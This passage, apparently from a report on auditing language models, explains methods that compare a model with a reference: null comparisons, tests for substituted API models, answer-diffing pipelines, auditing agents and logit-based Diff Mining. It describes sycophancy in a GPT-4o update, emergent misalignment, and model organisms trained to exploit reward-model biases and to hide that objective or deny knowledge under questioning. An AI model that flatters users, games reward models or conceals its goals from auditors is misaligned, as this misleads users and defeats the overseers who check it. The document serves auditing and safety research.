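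An auditor can reduce randomness in an open model's outputs by fixing the hardware and the batch size, but can't fix these for a commercial service. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, considers changing server load the main cause of this randomness, because it changes the batch size. Alternating requests between the two models at least makes busy periods more likely to affect both models, not just one.

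Sometimes the serving system is broken. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the peak, and nobody detected them for weeks.

### The null comparison

Some variation remains however careful the auditor is. The auditor therefore runs the whole procedure on two copies of the same model and counts the differences it reports, all of which are false alarms. This *null comparison* must use the same prompts, sample counts, grading and serving arrangements as the real comparison. Google DeepMind did this for its AI auditing agents and found that the false-alarm rate was generally low.

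In this example with invented numbers, an auditor wants to know whether a new release flatters users more than the previous one. The auditor draws 20 answers from each model to each of 1,000 prompts, and a grader marks every answer as flattering or not. The auditor flags a prompt if the two models' shares of flattering answers differ by at least a threshold, then repeats the procedure with two copies of the previous release.

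| Threshold | Prompts flagged, old against old | Prompts flagged, new against old | Share of flags probably due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 50 | 110 | 45% |
| 40 percentage points | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| 50 percentage points | 1 | 30 | 3% |

At a threshold of 30 points, chance accounts for about 50 of the 110 flags, so the auditor would waste almost half the follow-up work. At 50 points, nearly every flag marks a real difference, but the audit flags only about 29 real differences, compared with about 50 at a threshold of 40. An auditor who can check a flag in a minute might choose 40 points, but 50 is the better choice if each flag takes a day to investigate.

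The new release needs a null comparison too, because its answers may vary more than the old one's. The higher of the two resulting thresholds is safer. Testing more behaviours also produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests 200 behaviours, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, should expect ten.

A null comparison, which runs the method on identical models, needs many runs to show that the false alarm rate is low. If 50 runs produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be 6%, since a method with that rate would produce none about 5% of the time (0.94^50).

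A null comparison also accounts only for the sources of variation present when it was run. If both copies ran on one server on the same afternoon, the threshold may be far too low for comparing two models that different companies serve.

### Checking which model an API serves

Auditors often reach a model through an *API*, an interface that lets programs send it requests. The provider may have *quantised* the model (stored its weights with fewer bits) to save money, or replaced it with a cheaper one. The auditor would then be comparing the wrong models. Researchers who developed tests for this had to work out how much variation an honest provider can cause.

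Gao and colleagues' test compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, P from a trusted copy of the model and Q from the API. Let S be the average number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test computes

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

If the API serves the trusted model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source, and D is close to zero. To set the threshold, Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 null comparisons, drawing both sets of answers from the trusted copy and recording D each time. Shuffling the existing answers between the two sets and recomputing D needs no new answers, but it makes the test less sensitive. With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as quantisation with a median probability of 77%.

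In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints*, each a Llama model offered by one provider, and 11 failed. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights, which gave providers some leeway. On one task, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A failed test does not prove that a provider swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that D could be quite large even for the same model at a reputable provider, and concluded that differences in serving software can produce false results.

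*API-TAIL* dealt with this by widening the null comparison to include the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with various temperatures, penalties and system prompts. For each configuration, it found the threshold that would keep false alarms at 5% or less, then it used the highest of these thresholds. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%.

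Because of this much leeway, two older tests given 200 requests never detected that a provider was secretly answering 10% of them with another model. One was adapted from a test by Gao and colleagues. The other, by Zhu and colleagues, ranks each answer from the API against about 100 answers from a trusted copy and checks that no rank is unusually common, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

*API-TAIL*'s own test uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is under that model. It finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, because an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. In the main trials, the test detected 10% substitution between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

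However, the test never detected an older Qwen model used as the substitute when Qwen's own developer served it. When a third-party provider served the same model, the test detected it 69% of the time in long answers. The way a model is served can apparently hide a change of model, as well as make an unchanged model look like a different one.

Miao and colleagues' multiple-choice test doesn't need the model's weights and costs less than five US cents per audit. For each question, it adds up (observed count − expected count)² / expected count over all the options, where the expected counts are calculated as if both endpoints had the same preferences. It then combines the five results so that one very unusual result counts heavily, because a substitute may resemble the real model on most of the questions. For the four models on which they varied the number of requests, the test was right more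 than 99.5% of the time on average with 250 requests and matched settings. The test is sensitive to system prompts, so an endpoint that serves the real model may still fail if its system prompt is different.

An endpoint can also change during an audit. Chauvin and colleagues monitor for this by using the endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference. They look for prompts on which two tokens tie for most likely, so that even at temperature zero the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. An auditor who repeats such a check before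 and after the main comparison can tell whether either model changed in between.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update shows how a comparison can go wrong even with a suitable reference. The small trial that went well was an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

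The ratings were a poor measure of whether the model was too eager to please. OpenAI had just added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model that had learned to please users would therefore tend to do better in the A/B test. Including more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias.

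OpenAI's safety evaluations could not fill the gap, because the ones that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its research on related problems was not yet part of the release process. Its expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

To reduce the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on the night before it began restoring the previous version. An outsider comparing the two versions the next morning without knowing about the change would have underestimated the fault in the model itself.

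Outsiders also had little reason to look. OpenAI publishes *system cards* describing its safety tests for big launches, but it expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively. It later admitted that its release notes had included too little information about the changes.

Anthropic suggests that comparing the internals of the two versions might have flagged the sycophancy before release, though nobody has shown that it would. It would have been simpler to give both versions prompts in which users voice doubts or impulsive plans, and count how often each version encouraged them. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block a launch if testers objected, even when A/B tests looked good.

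## Comparing the answers two models give

An auditor who suspects that a new release flatters its users can count the flattering answers. An auditor with no particular suspicion has to read both models' answers side by side and look for differences, which is impractical for a thousand prompts. Researchers have therefore used other language models to do this reading. Some researchers collect answers to a fixed set of prompts and search them for patterns, while others let an AI agent write new prompts as it goes.

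### Describing the differences in words

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that later work builds on. GPT-4o reads a random sample of prompts in batches of five, with both models' answers, and proposes scales on which the answers differ, such as formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on each scale. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system drops any scale on which the judges barely agree or the two models barely differ. A simple classifier then uses the remaining scales to predict which model wrote which answer, and GPT-4o looks for new scales in the pairs that the classifier got wrong.

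With ten such scales, the classifier told Llama-3-70B's answers from those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 80% of the time. With ten scales that GPT-4o had listed without seeing any answers, it did so 72% of the time. Llama's answers were funnier and more heavily formatted, and they commented less on ethics.

Dunlap and colleagues checked their system against an earlier study in which 200 annotators compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and identified ten differences. The system found most of these but missed two. One was that ChatGPT makes up facts, and the other was that it answers the literal question where people pick up on hidden meaning. In a safety audit, the made-up facts would matter more than any difference in tone. A model needs knowledge of the subject to detect that an answer is false, but not to detect that one answer is more formal than another.

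Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues' 2026 study, mentioned earlier for its table counts, uses a similar pipeline. Kempf and colleagues collect one answer from each model to every prompt and then proceed in four steps:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both answers and lists the ways in which they differ, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
2. The program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" look the same. It turns each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups descriptions whose embeddings are close together.
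3. Gemini summarises each group as a single hypothesis that someone could test, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program restores the names and attributes the hypothesis to the model that most of the descriptions in the group had named. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, the program discards the group.

The 65% rule removes noise from large groups but not from small ones. Suppose that two models are equally wordy, so each description is equally likely to name either one. In a group of 100 independent descriptions, the chance that 65 or more name the same model is about 0.4%. In a group of ten, where the rule requires at least seven, the chance is 34%. A hypothesis from a small group therefore needs testing on new prompts before anyone relies on it.

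### Counting concepts with a reader model

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) proposes a way to find candidate differences with less compute. The auditor gives both models' answers to a third model, the *reader*, and records which latents in the reader's sparse autoencoder become active. The method uses only the reader's activations, so the auditor doesn't need access to the internals of the target or the reference.

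The method calculates the share of each model's answers in which a latent is active at least once, then subtracts one model's share from the other's. If a latent for tables is active in 14% of the target's answers and 1% of the reference's, the difference is 13 percentage points. A language model relabels the latents with the largest differences, using texts that activate them, and turns the labels into hypotheses.

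Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models and found that it clarified ambiguous questions 20 points more often. LLaVA-Next, a version of the text model Vicuna-7B fine-tuned to handle images, sometimes inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its text answers. Jiang and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself. When the system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated, its answers to programming tasks showed structured thinking 19 points more often. This does not show that Gemini tries to impress evaluators, because almost any system prompt changes a model's answers.

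The reader can only report concepts that its dictionary contains. Jiang and colleagues used Goodfire's dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B, but found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that the other descriptions may be missing because Goodfire, the company that published the dictionary, had removed many harmful features. If so, the missing concepts are among those that a safety auditor most needs.

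Jiang and colleagues had given the reader only the answers. Kempf and colleagues added the prompt, because "Yes, you should do it" can be good or terrible advice, depending on the question.

### Testing the two methods on the same models

Kempf and colleagues ran both methods on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept a separate 500 prompts for testing the hypotheses. On each test prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as the judge. It sees one hypothesis and both answers, in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis is about. The verdict J is 1 if the behaviour is stronger in the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it is stronger in the other, and 0 if the judge can't find it or can't tell the answers apart. For a hypothesis h and n test prompts,

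frequency(h) = (number of prompts where J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy(h) = (number of prompts where J = 1) / (number of prompts where J ≠ 0)

The first model they tested was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B that had received fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Such training can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. These are some of the hypotheses about the fine-tuned model:

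| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Descriptions | 100% | 3.4% |
| Gives much shorter answers | Descriptions | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Often makes up facts | Descriptions | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Gives advice that is counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or against common practice | Reader model | 96.5% | 17.2% |
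| Promotes aggressive or rapid growth strategies | Reader model | 82.4% | 3.4% |

The judge saw harmful advice on 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%), and each time it rated the fine-tuned model's advice as worse. If the two models were equally harmful, the chance of all 17 verdicts going against the fine-tuned model would be 1 in 131,072, so the difference is real. But 17 cases are too few to show that the accuracy is exactly 100%, since a true accuracy of 84% would still produce a perfect score about 5% of the time.

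The 3.4% also depends on the prompts. Most WildChat users aren't asking for advice that could go badly wrong, and an auditor who asked only about money would probably see a much higher figure. The figure also depends on how bad advice is described. The reader-model method's broader description applied to 86 prompts, five times as many.

Earlier work, including Jiang and colleagues', scored each hypothesis by the difference between the two models' rates. In terms of Kempf and colleagues' two measures, that score is

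frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Harmful advice scores 0.034 and short answers score 0.73, so an auditor who ranked hypotheses by this score would put short answers far above harmful advice. Reporting frequency and consistency separately lets the auditor look for differences that are rare but consistent, as many serious faults would be.

The fine-tuned model's answers really were shorter, too, averaging 68 tokens compared with the original's 496, but only the method based on written descriptions detected this. The reader-model method checks whether a concept appears in an answer, so it detects length only indirectly. Long answers also have more room for every concept, so a large difference in length may distort many of that method's counts.

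Both methods were less accurate on two successive releases of a real product, the versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite mentioned earlier. The average accuracy of the hypotheses was 63% with written descriptions and 72% with the reader model, compared with more than 87% for both methods on the deliberately altered models. Both methods detected the increase in tables. The share of answers with typeset equations had also risen, from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge found the table difference on 11.4% of the test prompts, close to the 13.9% that a direct count gave for the newer version, so it seems reliable for features this easy to see. But three other models all rated the table difference 1 out of 5 for how interesting it was.

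Overall, Kempf and colleagues found the two methods about equally good. Written descriptions tended to give broader hypotheses, such as "uses tables", where the reader model detected more of the pipe and hyphen characters used to draw a table. Jiang and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for the reader model. It found larger differences, and the language-model methods they built for comparison cost two to eight times as much.

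The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kempf and colleagues had improved the language-model method and stopped relying on the combined score. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the reader model's hypotheses held up more often than the alternatives mainly when one model was compared with several others, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs. The reader model also saves the most processing when there are many models, because it processes each model's answers only once. For a single pair of releases, an auditor can reasonably choose the written descriptions, which are easier to understand.

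### What 1,000 prompts can miss

Suppose that the target does something dangerous in one answer out of 1,000. The chance that at least one of 1,000 answers shows it is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

More than a third of audits would therefore contain no examples. One example is also unlikely to be enough for a method that looks for recurring patterns. If the method needs at least five similar descriptions to form a group, the chance of getting five examples is about 0.4%, and the auditor would need about 9,200 prompts to raise it to 95%.

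Even if the auditor guessed the behaviour correctly, a test on 500 new prompts would have only a 39% chance of including at least one example of it.

Repeating the same prompts helps to find behaviour that could occur by chance on any of them, but not behaviour triggered by one unusual kind of prompt, such as a question about a particular company, unless the set includes prompts of that kind.

### Separating real side effects from noise

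When an audit tests hundreds of hypotheses, some will pass by luck. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, designed their method to account for this. They first group prompts on related subjects. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ.

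A cheaper model then tests the hypothesis on prompts that GPT-5 was not given. Unlike Kempf and colleagues' judge, it is given only one answer at a time, and it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the first model. The ratings are used to calculate an *AUC* (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a random answer from the first model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

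For each AUC, Pope and colleagues calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least that good if the hypothesis were useless. To limit false discoveries, they then use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p(i) ≤ (i / M) × 0.05

where i is its position in the list and M is the number of hypotheses. The procedure accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted hypotheses should then be false discoveries. If 108 out of 135 pass, about five of them may be wrong.

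More ratings allow the test to detect weaker differences. With N ratings per hypothesis, split evenly between the models, the smallest AUC that counts as significant is about

0.5 + z / √(3N)

where z depends on how strict the test is. At the strictness that the procedure requires if only one of 135 hypotheses passes, z is about 3.4. The AUC must then reach 0.68 with 120 ratings, but only 0.60 with 400. Halving the smallest detectable gap takes four times as many ratings.

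Pope and colleagues tested whether the method finds known changes by secretly instructing a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personalities and comparing it with the same model without the instruction. They ran the method four times for each personality, with prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the right personality, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis. The test was fairly easy because the instruction affected nearly every answer. Almost all the hypotheses passed, with an average AUC of 0.94.

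They then examined three real changes to open models, using three public sets of prompts. Persona contains statements that a model might agree or disagree with, BOLD contains the beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
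|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a stronger model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The fact-editing technique ROME alters a model's weights directly to change one fact at a time, and is supposed to leave everything else alone. After ten edits, one of which concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model often digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. The standard way to score Persona compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the answer, and by that measure the edits had hardly changed the model. The difference appeared only when Pope and colleagues let it write a longer answer.

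In the unlearning experiment, the developers had tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. The Persona prompts revealed no side effects, even though Pope and colleagues used 400 ratings per hypothesis, more than for either of the other changes. But on the Wikipedia sentences, the altered model more often left blanks or gave wrong facts. The effect was mild, with AUCs no higher than 0.64. An auditor who used only the Persona prompts would have concluded that the unlearning was harmless.

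The first experiment is harder to interpret. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The trained version stayed on the subject and said it was an AI without personal goals, while the original drifted and sometimes welcomed autonomy or secrecy. Pope and colleagues suggest that the trained version picked up R1's good behaviour along with its reasoning. But the original appears to have had only pretraining, so part of the difference may arise because it isn't a chatbot.

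A hypothesis that passes the test can still contain errors, because GPT-5 often packs several differences into one hypothesis and the judge can tell the models apart from just one of them. Pope and colleagues also had GPT-5 summarise the accepted hypotheses into themes, such as the edited model's greater tolerance of deception, but they did not test the themes. An auditor should test any theme that matters on its own set of prompts. Writing and testing a hypothesis costs about nine US cents, so all 200 for one change cost about $18.

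### Agents that write their own prompts

With a fixed set of prompts, an auditor can't follow up on a clue. A human auditor who saw the target give one odd answer about medicines would ask more questions about medicines, and Google DeepMind built an AI agent that does the same. Each run begins with one of 50 seed prompts, which are ordinary requests, such as asking how to boil an egg or turn down a job. The agent then has up to ten turns. In each turn, it can send prompts to both models and receive up to five answers from each before deciding what to try next.

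Under its instructions, the agent must assume that the models are identical until the evidence against this is significant at the 5% level. When it suspects a difference, it must try other prompts, look for cases that contradict its hypothesis and work out when the difference appears. It then reports one difference or none.

With so few answers, the agent is best at finding differences that are nearly always present. Suppose it gets five answers from each model to a single prompt. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a difference is significant only if the behaviour appears in at least four more of one model's answers than of the other's, such as four against none. A behaviour that appears in 10% of a model's answers has only a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five (1 − 0.9^5). The agent can repeat the prompt to gather more evidence, but it first needs a reason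 to suspect a difference.

The reports on real models fit this pattern. Asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often called him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's sex and name. A difference more important for safety is that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite always refused requests for unsafe or illegal content, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied. Google DeepMind spot-checked its findings and says they held up.

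The agent's false-alarm rate in the null comparison was already low. Google DeepMind expects that using a separate agent to test hypotheses would reduce it further, because the same agent currently proposes each hypothesis and judges whether it is right.

To measure what the agent misses, the researchers planted behaviours in one copy of a model. They combined seven triggers with three behaviours: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British spelling. Some triggers were easy to hit, such as a prompt in English, because all 50 seeds were in English. But only four seeds mentioned an animal, and none contained a spelling mistake, so the agent had to introduce mistakes itself to hit that trigger. The model received the secret instruction only after another model confirmed that the trigger was present, because the instruction might otherwise have changed its other answers.

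A finding earned half a point for the right trigger and half for the right behaviour, with partial credit for narrower descriptions. The agent often found all or part of the answer. In one run it reported that the altered model replied in French to English prompts of up to about 175 characters. The real limit was 30 words, and the finding got full marks. The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. An auditor who knows what a model does wrong but not when would struggle to estimate how many users it affects. Google DeepMind cautions that its choice of triggers may explain the gap.

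### Does the second model help?

An agent that studies one model on its own can also find faults, and costs less to run. Google DeepMind gave a nearly identical agent access to only the altered model. Single-model agents often noticed behaviours as obvious as answering in French, so the researchers planted subtler ones, such as writing about 10% more than usual, reversing the model's habits for typesetting mathematics, or changing how far it indented Python code. The agent with access to two models almost always scored higher.

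This is direct evidence that a reference helps, but the test used behaviours that are easier to find by comparison. Indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four and giving answers 10% longer than usual count as faults only because they depart from the reference, and nobody can detect the extra length without knowing the usual length. Recommending a dangerous dose of a drug is a fault whatever the reference does, and an agent that knows some medicine might notice it without a second model. The agent with two models could also collect twice as many answers per request, which may account for some of its advantage.

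One of the single-model agent's failures illustrates how comparison can miss faults that both models share. In a test where the planted behaviour was a change in indentation, the agent instead reported that the model named nearly all dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby, and it scored zero. The habit may well have been real. If so, the unaltered copy would have had it too, since the two differed only in the planted behaviour, and an agent comparing them would have had no reason to report it. Running a few single-model audits alongside the comparison takes little extra work and might catch such faults.

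### The model that assumed its user was a woman

Both the fixed-prompt methods and Google DeepMind's agent failed on the Gemma model organism described earlier. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made it by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 first-person questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a woman. Other examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers also trained a version that assumed the user was a man. They mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations from the public Alpaca dataset to avoid the strong traces that narrow training leaves in activations.

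Cywiński and colleagues then asked questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original Gemma did when told the gender, so the training had worked, at least on questions of this kind.

According to Kempf and colleagues' methods, the model gave shorter answers, repeated itself and made up facts. Besides the short, plain answers already mentioned, Google DeepMind's agent reported fewer reminders that the model was an AI, for example in answers to medical questions. Having fewer reminders could matter for safety, but nobody had introduced this change on purpose.

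The failure has two possible explanations. Kempf and colleagues argue for one of them, that the assumption did not surface in the answers. They first confirmed that the fine-tuned model assumes the user is a woman when asked what to wear to a wedding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated how likely each of their 1,000 prompts was to bring out the assumption, and only 57 looked suitable. The researchers drew 200 new answers to each of these from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed the user was a woman, and the original Gemma made the assumption at least as often as the fine-tuned version. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

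At a rate of 7%, the 57 prompts would have produced about four relevant answers from each model in the original comparison, so the two methods had almost no evidence to use. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge inconsistently counted the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user. But two different judging models both gave low rates and showed no significant difference between the models being compared.

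*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds evidence that the assumption is weak outside the training questions. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave the model tasks where gender matters but isn't mentioned, such as translating a sentence into French when the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The version trained to assume a woman still assumed a man 23% of the time.

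Google DeepMind instead blames the model organism. It thinks fine-tuning damaged the model in ways that were easier to notice than the planted assumption, and it suspects that many model organisms are "lobotomized" like this. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* makes the related criticism that existing comparisons of fine-tuned models with their base models don't isolate the unusual behaviour auditors want to find.

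The first explanation fits Kempf and colleagues' result better. Their methods list many differences, so they can report a subtle one even when there is an obvious one, and the researchers checked directly that the assumption was almost absent from the answers. The second explanation is more convincing for Google DeepMind's agent. The agent was free to ask about weddings, but each run ends with a single finding, and almost any prompt would have revealed that one model wrote long, formatted answers and the other didn't. That difference may have come from the Alpaca conversations, whose answers are typically short and plain. If so, conversations meant to make the model organism more realistic gave the agent something easier to find.

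The model organism only partly explains the agent's failure, because real releases also include many style changes that are easier to see than a dangerous fault. Auditors need methods that can set aside known differences. Dunlap and colleagues' system does this by returning to the pairs of answers that its existing scales can't explain. Pope and colleagues' method has an optional instruction to find something new, which lists the themes already covered. Auditors could give an agent the same kind of list after each run.

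Comparing the versions of Gemma trained to assume a woman and a man with each other would help to settle which explanation is right. They went through almost the same fine-tuning, so they should share most of the damage and differ mainly in the assumed gender. If the agent then found the assumed gender, the damage had probably hidden it before. If the agent failed even when it started from questions about clothes and health, the assumption was probably too weak to find in a few answers. Auditors of real models rarely have such a closely matched reference, but a developer can make one by repeating the fine-tuning without the data it suspects.

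## Comparing next-token scores on ordinary text

Comparing answers shows only the tokens that each model chose, not the scores (logits) of all the others. Fine-tuning can raise a token's score almost everywhere without making it likely enough to appear. Kocher and colleagues took a small Qwen model fine-tuned on false baking advice and compared its logits with the original model's at 30,000 positions in unrelated web text. The logit of "cake" was higher in the fine-tuned model at 29,862 of those positions, and the average rise was 2.94.

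If the other logits stay the same, a rise of 2.94 multiplies a token's odds by about 19 (e^2.94). Suppose "cake" had a one-in-a-million chance of coming next in an article about trains. Its chance would now be about 19 in a million, so the model would write the word out of place about once every 50,000 tokens. An auditor reading the model's answers would probably never notice, but the change is visible in the scores at nearly every position.

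### Counting the tokens that rise

Kocher and colleagues built their method, Diff Mining, on this effect. Neither model writes anything. Both read the same web pages, and the auditor records their logits for the next token at each position. The rest is counting:

1. At each position, subtract the reference's logit from the target's for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Keep the K tokens whose logits rose the most at that position.
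3. Count the positions at which each token was among those K.
4. Rank the tokens by this count and report the top K.

Here is an invented example with three positions, five tokens and K set to 2. The text is "The train leaves", and the numbers are the changes in each token's logit.

| Token | After "The" | After "The train" | After "The train leaves" | Times in the top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | +2.9 | +3.1 | +2.6 | 3 |
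| oven | +1.8 | +0.9 | +1.7 | 2 |
| early | −0.4 | +1.2 | +0.1 | 1 |
| at | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0 |
| station | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0 |

The auditor would report "cake" and "oven", although the text is about a train and both models would presumably continue it with "at" or "early".

Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 text samples, the first 30 positions of each, and a K of 100. They chose these settings by varying one at a time on a single small model. Results on that model were good with any K of 100 or more, about ten positions per sample, and a few hundred samples. Taking the mean or median rise of each token instead of counting gave noisy results or none.

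Vocabularies often contain 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, so a token picked at random would be in the top 100 at only 0.05% to 0.1% of positions. In one test model, "cats" was in the top 100 at 11.7% of positions. That model had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences from another model. The sequences never mentioned animals, so reading them would not have revealed the preference.

The method always returns K tokens, even when nothing important has changed. The usual null comparison, between two identical copies, doesn't help much because their logits differ only by rounding errors. A better control would be to fine-tune the reference on harmless data of a similar kind and see which tokens rise anyway.

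### Separating several training subjects

A model fine-tuned on two subjects will produce one list with both mixed together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues use *non-negative matrix factorisation*, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They build a table M with a row for each position and a column for each token. Each row contains the sizes of the K largest rises, with zeros everywhere else. The technique then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, such that

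M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each topic at each position. Suppose the columns are "cake", "oven", "code" and "script", and two positions have the rises (4, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 3, 3). Two topics, baking (2, 1, 0, 0) and programming (0, 0, 1, 1), account for both positions. The first position is twice the baking topic, and the second is the baking topic plus three times the programming topic. No calculation could separate the two topics if they rose in the same proportion at every position.

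Kocher and colleagues tested this on a model that had learned false baking advice and false claims about comments in computer code. They asked for five topics. One contained "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery" and the Chinese word for baking. Another contained "Code", "Script" and "Source", with one stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL" and "ENTION", which came from the headings of the training documents. The last two grouped tokens by form, such as lower-case word endings. An auditor who didn't know the training subjects would have had to choose the number of topics and work out which ones mattered.

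### A model trained to hide 52 beliefs

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an *auditing game*, in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model tried to please *reward models*, the models that score answers during training, by exploiting their supposed flaws. Not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a public version from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, in three stages:

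1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model to favour those that exploited the most biases. They left five biases out of this stage, but the model came to exploit those more often too.
3. Claude questioned the model in many different ways to make it confess, and they trained it to conceal its objective under such questioning.

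Confessions then fell almost to zero, even when Claude already knew the secret. Asking the model to write the user's next message, or to finish a paragraph about an assistant that behaves strangely, stopped working after the third stage.

The model concealed its reasons for exploiting the biases, but it still exploited them about as often as before. With the right prompts, an auditor could therefore have noticed some of the biases by comparing its answers with the original Llama's. Sheshadri and colleagues' tests of the model's outputs looked for confessions or mentions of reward models, so they don't show how well such a comparison would have worked.

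Kocher and colleagues compared the model's logits with the original's on ordinary web pages. In a single pass, without any questions about the biases, they found tokens related to at least a third of the 52. They then tried other texts. These are some of the tokens they found:

| Text | Token | Share of positions | Related belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise a certain feature in programs written in Kotlin |
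| Web pages | chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate, however unsuitable |
| Web pages | decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days" |
| Multilingual text | color | 16.8% | They prefer answers in Spanish that contain a colour word |
| School maths problems | odds | 14.5% | They prefer probabilities written as odds |

Colour words were also among the top tokens for Spanish text. Neither "color" nor "odds" was among the top tokens for web pages, so an auditor who used only web pages would probably have missed both beliefs. Repeating the method on other languages and subjects takes little compute, because each model only has to process the text.

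The figure of a third overstates what someone could learn without the list of 52 beliefs, because Kocher and colleagues used the list to match tokens to beliefs. For example, they counted "math" towards the belief that reward models like answers which reassure users that maths is difficult, but someone without the list would learn only that the model had changed in some way related to maths. The ranking also doesn't separate clues from noise, since "Hindi", which is related to a planted belief, and "for", which isn't, were both in the top 100 at 7.7% of positions. But "AI" was in the top 100 at about 60% of positions, which hints at what the beliefs have in common.

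The documents also taught the model that reward models penalise health answers for telling the user to see a doctor. Leaving out this advice is more dangerous than adding unwanted chocolate, but the top tokens for web pages include nothing about doctors or medicine. Diff Mining counts only increases in a token's score, so it is poorly suited to finding faults of omission. An auditor can look for these by swapping the two models, which turns the largest decreases into the largest increases.

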